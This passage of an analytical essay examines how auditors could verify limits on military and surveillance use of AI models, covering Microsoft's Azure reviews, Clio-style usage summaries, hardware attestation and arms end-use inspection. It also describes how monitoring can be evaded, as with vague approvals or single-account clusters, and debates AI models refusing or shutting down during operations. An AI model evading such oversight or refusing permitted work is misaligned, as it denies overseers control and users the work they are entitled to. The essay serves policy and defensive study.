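Mass surveillance may be easier to detect than surveillance of one person, provided that all the requests are recorded in a single log. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that searches a huge database of messages and gives every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. One request might contain a few messages and ask for a number from one to ten, and a classifier could easily judge it harmless. A million requests with the same wording and different names would be hard to miss. The auditor should therefore count near-identical requests as well as scoring each one.

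Analysis of bought data is harder to audit, and it was central to the American dispute. According to a leaked Amodei memo reported by The Decoder, the Pentagon offered near the end of the negotiations to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". If a signed contract had included the phrase, an auditor with complete logs would still have needed purchase records to check compliance.

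OpenAI's clause covers only intentional surveillance, and logs are also weak evidence of intent. A model's answers could contain thousands of Americans' names as a by-product of some other task. If the criteria were based on whether surveillance was foreseeable instead, auditors could often judge from the request and the attached data.

Usage logs provide only indirect evidence that a model is being used in a weapon. Suppose requests arrive every three seconds through the night, each with a photograph, and the answers contain only coordinates in a fixed format. A program is almost certainly sending the photographs and reading the answers. It might be guiding a drone or drawing a map for an officer to study later. A classifier like those OpenAI runs would receive the same photographs and coordinates in both cases, so the auditor has to trace where the coordinates went.

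## Gathering evidence without reading the customer's data

If a customer refuses to let an auditor read its logs, some evidence is still available. The supplier keeps bills and emails, software can summarise conversations without a person reading them, and some hardware can sign a record of the programs it ran. Microsoft relied on bills and emails in 2025 when it investigated how the Israeli military used Azure, its cloud platform.

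### Microsoft's two reviews

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, a later AP article carried by SecurityWeek, says the military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages that it transcribed and translated. Internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit.

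In May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

In the same statement, Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it said. The finding of "no evidence" therefore applied to only part of the ministry's computing.

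Microsoft probably knew more about one small part of the relationship. In the weeks after the October attack, it gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages, outside its standard contracts. It approved some requests and denied others. The government presumably had to explain what each request was for, which a customer buying more storage doesn't have to do.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian published an investigation with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the commander of Unit 8200 had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit then built a system that stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day. According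 to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), leaked documents indicated that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on servers in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response* records that Microsoft told the newspaper it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store.

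Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with a consulting firm for technical help. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. Neither Microsoft nor the firms opened the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the review had instead used the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

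Smith wrote that those records, which included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services. It did not publicly name the unit or say outright that anyone had broken its terms, but Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that it privately told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated the terms by storing surveillance data in Azure.

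The practical effect may have been small. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, one of the employees who lost their jobs or were arrested after protesting the company's work with Israel, called the decision unprecedented but pointed out that most of the contract remained intact.

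### Why the second review found more

One possible explanation is that the reviewers were answering different questions. The May statement was mainly about whether Microsoft's technology had helped to target or harm people. The August review was about storing data from mass surveillance, and a storage bill is much better evidence of such storage than of involvement in an airstrike. But the May statement also said there was no evidence of any breach of the terms, and Smith says Microsoft has refused for more than two decades to provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The first reviewers should therefore have looked for mass surveillance too.

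The Guardian also gave the second review a specific lead about what the data might be, which a bill for 11,500 terabytes does not show. That much storage could hold about 400 million hours of phone calls at 64 kilobits per second, the rate of an ordinary digital phone line, or about 5 million hours of drone video at 5 megabits per second. Smith credited The Guardian's outside sources with information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". But the first reviewers also had something to follow up, because the Associated Press had connected Azure with Unit 8200 and mass surveillance in February.

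The choice of whom to interview may matter most. Hasnain's *‘A million calls an hour’* quotes The Guardian as saying that documents suggest Microsoft engineers understood the data would include audio files. Some staff in Israel, including veterans of Unit 8200, appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. Reviewers would miss this, even after interviewing dozens of employees, if they chose the wrong people or if those people kept quiet. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, as did several managers responsible for governance.

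Greater independence is a less likely explanation, because Microsoft chose the outside firm both times. The second review also had no more access to customer content than the first. Business records can therefore be good evidence, but someone has to search them with a specific suspicion in mind. Interviews alone are a poor basis for saying that a customer kept its promises.

### Customer privacy and its critics

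Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which said Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The Decoder objects that the investigation never established what the military had stored or how it had used the data. It also notes that the summary doesn't mention the departures from Microsoft Israel.

Smith defends the decision not to look on the grounds that customers' privacy is a fundamental right and that protecting it has business value, because customers need to be able to rely on Microsoft's services. His argument is serious, since a hospital would hesitate to store patient records with a supplier that opened files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But the Palestinians whose calls were recorded also had a claim to privacy, and nobody asked for their consent. A rule against looking even after the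 supplier has found supporting evidence mainly protects the customer under suspicion.

Investigators can gather evidence without reading all of a customer's data. Microsoft gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, which put the burden of explanation on the ministry, since it knew how it had used them. The summary does not mention any reply. A contract could go further and let an examiner acceptable to both sides open a small sample of files after a credible allegation.

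The summary also announced five changes:

1. Microsoft will strengthen its human rights checks before it signs national security contracts.
2. It will review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
3. It will periodically review its use policies and how they apply when a project grows or a conflict begins.
4. It will give employees more guidance on the policies and on when to raise a question.
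5. It has opened a channel called "Trusted Technology Review", where employees can report concerns anonymously.

According to אדלסון (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*, a report on the Israeli news site ynet, the five changes apply to work with security bodies around the world. The reporting channel could have revealed what the engineers knew, if they were willing to use it. The review of clearances addresses a related problem, since an employee with a local clearance may know what a customer is doing but not be allowed to tell headquarters. None of the changes gives Microsoft a right to inspect content or requires a customer to record its purposes.

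An auditor of an AI developer can use invoices and support tickets. Invoices may show how much text each customer sent to the model, which features it bought and when its use jumped, while support tickets may describe what the customer was trying to build. If an agency says it uses a model to draft letters but is billed for 10 million hours of transcription, the auditor has good grounds to ask for an explanation. The bill alone would not show whether the agency was transcribing intercepted calls or old court hearings.

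### How Clio summarises conversations

Developers hold the conversations themselves on their own services, and they have built tools to describe these without showing them to anyone. An early example is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, built at Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. It is told to leave out private information.
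2. Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining cluster, again without private information.
5. Another check by a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
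6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that rate, summarising the 10 million sessions in the earlier example would have cost about $4,900.

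Clio can also find misuse that nobody thought to look for, which a classifier trained on known violations may miss. It uncovered a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned them. This kind of coordinated misuse can be invisible in any single conversation. Surveillance that scores a population one person at a time might produce a similar pattern.

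However, the rule that protects privacy in the third step can hide a violation. If one office made all the prohibited requests, their cluster would contain a single account, and Clio would discard it. Anthropic's safety version of Clio doesn't have this limitation, and *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a few authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. An auditor looking for violations would need that version, which gives customers much less privacy.

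### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and tried it with outside researchers. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but never saw the conversations themselves. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which is a useful precedent for auditors.

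The pilot also showed how such summaries can mislead. A badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public set of AI conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. In the instructions for writing summaries, clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour are also "slightly preferred". An auditor who asked "what kind of surveillance is this?" without offering "none" as an answer would get many conversations wrongly labelled as surveillance.

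Anthropic also reviewed every cluster before releasing it, and altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them in each study. It says the material on misuse that it withheld described how users had got around its safeguards. Withholding this from the public is sensible, but an auditor testing those safeguards would need it, so the audit contract should give the auditor the full set of clusters under confidentiality.

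Outside specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) found that outsiders could extract private information through a local copy of Clio. They argue that only formal guarantees are enough, and they think the Imperial test assumed too weak an adversary. Anthropic considers such attacks too difficult in practice to be worth the reward.

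### The cost of a mathematical guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers such a guarantee through a Google system that resembles Clio. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any one conversation has little effect on what the system publishes. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five methods with formal guarantees, describes Urania's central step as counting keywords for each cluster, adding noise to the counts and publishing only the most common words. In November 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied the system to real requests for Google's image generator, Nano Banana.

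The differential privacy guarantee limits what an auditor can find. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the designers choose. Smaller values give more privacy. Suppose ε is 1, so the factor is about 2.72, and an auditor's test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when no violation has occurred. If there has been exactly one prohibited conversation, the test can detect it at most 2.72 × 5%, or about 14%, of the time.

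For k conversations the factor rises to e^(kε), so with three violations the chance of detection is capped at about 95%. Differential privacy therefore does not prevent an auditor from finding a large surveillance programme, although the noise may still hide a small one. But it is designed to conceal any single case, and one case is enough to disprove a claim that nobody used a model for surveillance.

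### Whether any summaries cover governments

None of these published studies reports on a government deployment. Anthropic's studies covered people using consumer accounts. The results in the original Clio paper excluded business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its API, as did the 2026 pilot. Anthropic's *Claude for government* offers that API through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and separate Claude Gov models for classified networks on Amazon's cloud.

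The Department of War could run a similar tool on its own network, where Anthropic could not see the prompts. But Anthropic counts it as a harm if published data link an identifiable organisation to something it does in private, and an auditor of a single agency needs to make that link. A cluster titled "translate intercepted calls from one city" might be classified even if the tool had removed all the names.

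### What hardware can prove

Cryptographic evidence can prove that a particular program ran, without revealing the data it processed. Of the four methods in the table, only remote attestation is already in commercial use.

| Method | What it could show | What it leaves open | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | An approved program ran on genuine hardware | What happened on other machines | Commercial cloud services and working experiments |
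| Signed run records | Which model and safeguards handled each request | Why the user made the request | A design that extends existing security hardware |
| Compute accounting | No large amount of computing went to undeclared work | Small uses | Outlines, with unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Declared records match the traffic in and out of a data centre | Whether the declared work was allowed | A detailed design with a cost estimate |

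**Remote attestation** uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. When the enclave loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of it. The program handles a request, then computes a second hash from the request and the answer. The hardware puts both hashes in a document and signs it with a key whose authenticity traces back to the chip maker or cloud provider. An auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of the approved version. If the auditor is also allowed to see the request and answer, the second hash shows that they belong to this run.

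Jin and colleagues built a system that does this for guardrails, programs that check an AI agent's requests or answers. They ran it on Amazon's cloud and tried to cheat it by changing the guardrail's code, the signed document or the answer. The checks caught all 210 attempts. The protection made responses about 34% slower on average, and the rented computer cost $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01.

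The proof covered less than a customer might assume. One of the guardrails recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and the signature would be valid even when that guardrail was wrong. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. The agent also called a model on an outside provider's servers, so the document did not prove which model had answered. An auditor would have to trust that provider or have the model run in protected hardware too.

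That is harder for large models, which run on many chips at once. In April 2025, the protection available for AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed protected computing for AI systems as something for companies and governments to implement. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of an attestation also depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer. A defence ministry and the auditor may struggle to find a manufacturer they both trust, because the ministry may distrust foreign ones and the auditor may distrust those from the ministry's own country.

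**Signed run records** would extend this to every use of a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. This processor would sign "receipts" describing which data the chip processed and how. It could combine many receipts into a single statement, such as "this model handled every request behind this filter", while keeping the details private.

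One use Petrie and colleagues suggest is proving that safeguards against military use were in place. A developer could then show that a filter meant to block targeting requests had checked every answer, even on a network the developer could not access. The filter might still let through the aerial photograph of the damaged town. The suggestion is one item in a long list, and Petrie and colleagues call these mechanisms rough sketches that may not all be practical.

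**Compute accounting** checks whether anything is missing from the records. The auditor works out how much computing a data centre could have done and subtracts everything the operator has accounted for. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. The receipts cover 700,000 of these and the chips were demonstrably idle for 15,000, which leaves 5,000 unexplained. That is 0.7% of the total, but if a chip can answer 4,500 requests an hour, the unexplained hours are enough for 22.5 million requests. The 100 prohibited requests in the earlier example would occupy one chip for about 80 seconds.

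Baker and colleagues studied the method as a way to verify international rules on work that keeps thousands of chips busy for months, and it suits that purpose. They suggest that power meters could help estimate a data centre's total work, but small deployments could go undetected within the meters' margin of error. Their examples of rules states might verify include a limit on military AI that restricts the use of weapons data in large models. Checking compliance with that rule would test how someone trained a model, not what a customer did with a general-purpose one.

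**Network taps** record what passes between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that hashes all this traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The operator must keep the original data. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the auditor.

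Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Optical splitters copy the light in the cable, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the auditor. The device also rewrites parts of each data packet and adjusts the packet's timing so that the operator cannot send out hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The design assumes that someone physically watches the building for cables that bypass the tap.

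If an operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, an auditor who checked 3,200 of them at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record, regardless of the total number of records. The formula is the same as for sampling flags, so detecting very rare cases would again require far larger samples.

### Searching secret logs without opening them

These methods could be combined to search a customer's logs without showing them to the auditor. The auditor would supply a surveillance classifier, and a secure enclave would run it on every request. The auditor would receive only the number of flags and a signed proof that the enclave ran the right classifier. This is plausible because Petrie and colleagues report that researchers have built a prototype for testing a secret model with secret questions.

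In the earlier example, the total number of flags would include about 100,000 false ones and 90 true ones. Random variation would typically change the number of false flags by about 300 either way, so the total would look much the same with or without the violations. Somebody still has to read the flagged requests to find the real violations, so a private search cannot keep all of the customer's data private.

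### Why the hardware cannot see the purpose

Even perfect records would seldom show why someone used a model. Petrie and colleagues concede that "malicious intent is not a technical property observable on-chip". For example, if a relief coordinator and a targeting officer sent the same photograph and question to the same model, their requests would have identical hashes.

Verifying use remains difficult even when the chip is inside the weapon. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers whether secure chips in drones could prove that a person has to approve certain actions. It calls the idea speculative, partly because an army might replace the chip in wartime. According to the paper, a chip cannot easily detect even that it is controlling a drone, and determining whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs is harder still.

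A developer could instead promise something that can be checked with hardware, such as that a civilian model runs only in named civilian data centres. The developer could encrypt the model's files so that only approved machines could open them, and signed records could show that no copy had gone elsewhere. This would be strong evidence against a secret copy on a military network. But a military officer with an ordinary account could use the civilian model over the internet, so the auditor would also have to check who the customers were.

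## Checking use on the customer's side

When bills, logs and hardware records leave a user's purpose unclear, the customer's paperwork may show it. An inspector has to go to the customer to read that paperwork.

In the example of the aerial photograph of the damaged town, an inspector at the desk where the request began can see which program displays the model's answer and what the user can do next. The user might send a water lorry from a relief agency's map or add the bridge to a target list in a targeting tool. The inspector can also read the order that led the officer to open the photograph, check whether anyone approved that kind of work, and trace the answer to a delivery schedule or a strike report.

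An inspection is also the best way to judge whether people really review what a model proposes. Suppose an officer accepted all 500 targets a model proposed, spending eight seconds on each. That suggests rubber-stamping, but the proposals may have been good and the officer may have studied the area all week. An inspector could help settle the question by slipping 20 proposals that a careful reviewer should reject, such as a lorry parked outside a clinic, into a training exercise and counting how many the officer accepts.

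### How governments check arms buyers

Governments that export weapons have sent inspectors to their customers for decades, a practice known as end-use monitoring. The United States runs three such programmes, divided by the seller and the type of goods sold.

Blue Lantern, run by the State Department, covers weapons and other defence articles that companies export under licence. Officials check buyers before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm that summarises the programme's annual reports, the department started checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. It closed more than 350 cases and rated 27% of them unfavourable, compared with more than a third the year before. The most common cause of an unfavourable rating in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases.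 These rates can't be generalised to all buyers, because the department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag parties for possible checks.

**Commerce Department end-use checks** cover goods with both civilian and military uses, as well as some firearms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 after shipment. An officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check.

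The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives results for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Officers rated 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, so its unfavourable rate is closer to the combined figure of about 20% than to 6%.

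The same audit found that staff had no common method for choosing whom to check. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed did not know or use the bureau's guide to high-risk transactions.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. From 2020 to 2024, the bureau selected 642 of 9.3 million exports for a check after shipment, or about one in 14,600, although most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods. The audit found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the bureau's system and that officers had never carried out 23 of them. Managers learned of this backlog from the auditors. In 13 other cases with bad results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list.

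The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in a review of firearms exports that 26 of the 36 countries with the highest risk of diversion had no export control officer assigned to them in October 2024. Where no trained officer or visiting team was available, the bureau asked embassy staff to help with checks as a "favor". These staff included trade officers, whose normal job is to promote American exports. An AI company that sent its account managers to inspect their own customers would create the same conflict of interest.

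The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the US government itself supplies to other governments. Embassy officials must look at at least one American-supplied item each quarter, usually while doing other work. Missiles, night-vision devices and other sensitive items get enhanced monitoring, which means an annual count by serial number and an inspection of the storage site.

War makes it difficult even to count equipment. In June 2023, serial-number inventories were overdue for 59% of the sensitive equipment in Ukraine, measured by value, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024). The same office later published its *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025). Noury (2025) reports that by November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel, down from 69% before the war in Gaza.

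Even a complete count of equipment would not show how recipients use it. Pentagon officials told the GAO that the Golden Sentry programme "is not designed to verify how recipients use equipment", only whether they still have it and store it securely. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that the Pentagon gave Jeeps to Guatemala and later concluded that somebody there had used them to intimidate US embassy staff. A serial-number check would have accounted for every Jeep without detecting this misuse. The GAO recommended an evaluation of whether the programme gives reasonable assurance about use. The Pentagon agreed, but in December 2025 it was still arranging the study.

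When someone does report misuse, the follow-up is erratic. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), the Pentagon's tracker listed 158 possible violations in February 2025, and the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO examined 12 incidents. While investigations of them were open, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. In one case, the State Department decided that a suspicious use of an aircraft was not a violation because the agreement did not clearly define the limits on its use. A permitted-use claim can fail in the same way if it leaves a term undefined.

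Germany began on-site checks of arms exports in 2017 with a visit to India. The checks mainly cover small arms sold to governments outside the EU and NATO. Before the sale, the buyer signs an end-use certificate agreeing to a possible visit. German officials later check that the buyer still has the weapons.

### What carries over to software

The German clause is the easiest part to copy. A customer is more likely to agree to inspections while it still wants the product, so the right to inspect belongs in the original contract. Under Golden Sentry, governments similarly give assurances about use before delivery, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages the program.

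The two levels of monitoring would also be useful for AI models. A unit that uses a model to write training manuals needs little monitoring, while one that feeds it data on Americans or connects it to a weapon needs a great deal. For arms, a general, an admiral or a senior civilian must endorse any recommendation to put an item under enhanced monitoring, according to the DSCA. A developer and a defence ministry could instead write the criteria for enhanced monitoring into their contract, so that neither could later reclassify an awkward use alone.

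Commerce's "unverified" rating is also worth copying. It keeps a customer that refuses a visit from getting a clean record, without accusing it of a violation that nobody has shown. Commerce must also put buyers with this rating on its watch list. The China audit shows that this system works only if someone makes sure each check results in a rating.

Serial numbers can help inspectors notice a missing missile but not a copied AI model, because copying leaves the original in place. A matching hash does not show how many other copies exist. Confirming that an authorised copy is in the right building is also weak evidence of permitted use, because the same copy can serve both permitted and prohibited uses. Arms inspectors are best at confirming custody and weakest at establishing purpose, which is most of what a permitted-use audit requires.

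A system built around an AI model can store every request, the user's name and the destination of the answer, whereas night-vision goggles keep no record of whom a soldier watched through them. If the customer keeps these records, an inspector has more evidence of how the system was used than an official would get from looking at physical equipment.

The balance of power also differs. A government that inspects a foreign buyer can refuse the next sale, but an AI developer that wants to inspect its own government faces a large customer that also makes the laws the developer has to obey. This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer do the inspection.

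### Who could inspect the military

The table compares five candidates in the United States.

| Inspector | Legal access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Department of War's inspector general | Department records, but the Secretary can stop audits that need operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets | Works inside the Department; the President can remove the inspector general after notifying Congress | Publishes reports, often with redactions |
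| GAO | A legal right to agency records, which it can enforce in court, except for activities the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence | Works for Congress; its head has a 15-year term and the President cannot remove them | Publishes most reports; classified versions go to Congress |
| The congressional intelligence committees | Agencies must keep them informed of intelligence activities; they can issue subpoenas | Independent of the Department, but members belong to parties | Mostly work in secret; a full chamber can vote to release material |
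| Weapons reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Design and test records of the weapon under review | Senior officials of the Department | Do not normally publish |
| A cleared private auditor | Only what the contract grants | Depends on who chooses and pays, and on the Department for access | Only what the contract and a security review allow |

The Department's inspector general could probably start soonest because the office's staff have security clearances and experience with military records, but its independence is less secure. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The office has still published unwelcome findings since then, including those in its Israel audit that December.

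The GAO is more independent, and a contract signed by the Department would give it a clear standard to audit against. It normally works on topics that Congress assigns, so a committee would have to request the inspection. Its recommendations are not binding, as the unfinished Golden Sentry study shows. The exception for foreign intelligence is a larger problem for checking a claim about surveillance, because an agency would probably label the relevant work that way. The intelligence committees could examine that work, but they could not show their evidence, so a favourable finding might not persuade many people.

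Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, senior officials review certain weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They consider whether the design allows appropriate human judgment and whether tests show that the weapon works as intended. An inspector should ask for the evidence these reviews produce, but it does not show how a unit later used the weapon. Many systems that leave the choice of target to a person don't need a senior review at all, and software that only proposes targets may not count as a weapon. A model like Claude inside Maven could therefore help select thousands of targets without these officials ever reviewing it.

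A private auditor could be the only candidate assigned to check the developer's promise, but it would also have the weakest right of access to information. The most promising arrangement is probably for a private firm to audit the developer and for the GAO or the inspector general to examine the Department, both using the same written criteria.

### A protocol that reports only a conclusion

An inspector can report whether a customer kept to an agreed limit without publishing secrets. Suppose a military command approved 1,200 uses of a model over six months, under a rule requiring a named official to approve each one in writing. An inspection could work as follows.

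1. Before the period begins, the developer and the Department agree in writing what each limit means and which records the inspector may see.
2. When it ends, the Department gives the inspector a complete register of approvals that nobody can alter. Only then does the inspector draw 59 at random, so that no one can tidy the chosen files in advance. The inspector adds every approval that mentions data on Americans or a weapon, say another 41.
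3. For each of these 100 approvals, the inspector compares the stated purpose with the order behind it and with the requests that users made, then follows some of the answers to see where they went.
4. The inspector also draws 299 requests from the log and checks that each one falls under a current approval. This step can reveal work that nobody approved.
5. Where the records leave the purpose unclear, the inspector interviews the approving official and a user separately.
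6. All notes stay in the Department's secure building. For each limit, the inspector reports that the uses examined kept to it, that at least one did not, or that the evidence was not enough to tell.
7. A security officer may check the report for secrets but may not change a conclusion. If the Department blocks the report, the inspector may say so publicly.

The third step would take one person about 15 weeks, at six hours per approval. If the inspector found no violations in the 59 random files, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the approvals (60) covered a violation.

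The random sample would usually miss a single office that hid a surveillance project behind a harmless description, because it would include that office's approval only about 5% of the time. Even if the approval were sampled, the inspector might miss the project. If one request in 100 strayed from the stated purpose, an inspector who read 20 at random would find one that did about 18% of the time.

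A classifier running on the Department's own machines could narrow the search by comparing every request with the purpose on its approval, which is easier than judging a request alone. Questions about phone locations look ordinary in the logs of a mapping unit, but they would stand out under an approval for drafting letters. The inspector would read the worst mismatches as well as the random sample. An official could still defeat the comparison by wording the approval vaguely enough, so the agreed terms should let the inspector count a vague approval as a failure.

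Readers of a one-line conclusion cannot check the reasoning behind it, so they have to trust the inspector. The choice of inspecting institution therefore matters more than it would for a report with full evidence. It would help to have a second inspector with security clearance check the first one's work.

### Whether outsiders should limit military use at all

The Pentagon's main objection is to the limits themselves as well as to inspection. Dario Amodei was not elected, unlike the president and Congress, who answer for the armed forces. Axios summarises the Pentagon's view as that the military should make such decisions, "not executives in Silicon Valley". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to agree up to a point. Tillipman reports that he told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

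A second objection is that private limits may get soldiers killed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Officials told Axios that the military could not work if it had to argue with Anthropic over individual uses, whether before or after the fact. An audit takes place after the fact, so this complaint can apply to it too.

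One reply is that an inspector who checks an agreed term does not set policy. The Department can refuse a limit, in which case the developer has no such promise to advertise. If the Department accepts the limit, its own officials have made the decision, and the inspector only checks whether their subordinates followed it. This reply holds only when both parties have agreed on what the words mean, because an inspector who decided alone that "surveillance" includes searching purchased data would be making policy. The inspector should send such questions back to the parties and report any that they leave unresolved.

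The reply is also weak where the contract permits any lawful use and sets no other limits. The inspector could then find a violation only by concluding that the military had broken the law, which is for the courts to decide.

Katsas's warning about disruption is a better argument against refusals built into the model, or against a supplier's power to withdraw it, than against an inspector reading files six months later. Inspections would still burden officers, who would have to write approvals and keep records. Some might hesitate during an operation because a stranger could later question their choice. The protocol could let officers write an approval up to 72 hours after an urgent use, keep names out of the report, and forbid the inspector from discussing individual uses with the developer. These concessions would address much of the practical objection, though probably not the concern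 that officers would hesitate.

Some limits are also closer to a manufacturer's warning than to a political demand. A source told Axios that AI companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in certain situations, whereas a metal can be tested to see how much heat it withstands. A company that says its engine will fail above a certain temperature is not dictating military strategy. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The argument does not work for mass surveillance, because a more reliable model would make it easier. A developer that objects to mass surveillance is making a moral and political judgment. It has no special authority to impose that judgment on an elected government, though it may still decline to sell.

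Tillipman objects to private limits for the opposite reason. She thinks contracts are too weak to set them, since contracts are made without public deliberation, aren't durable, and bind only the parties that signed them. Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." If he is right, an inspection could confirm that the military had kept its agreement with one developer even though it was doing the prohibited work with another's model. There may also be fewer limits to inspect. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies.

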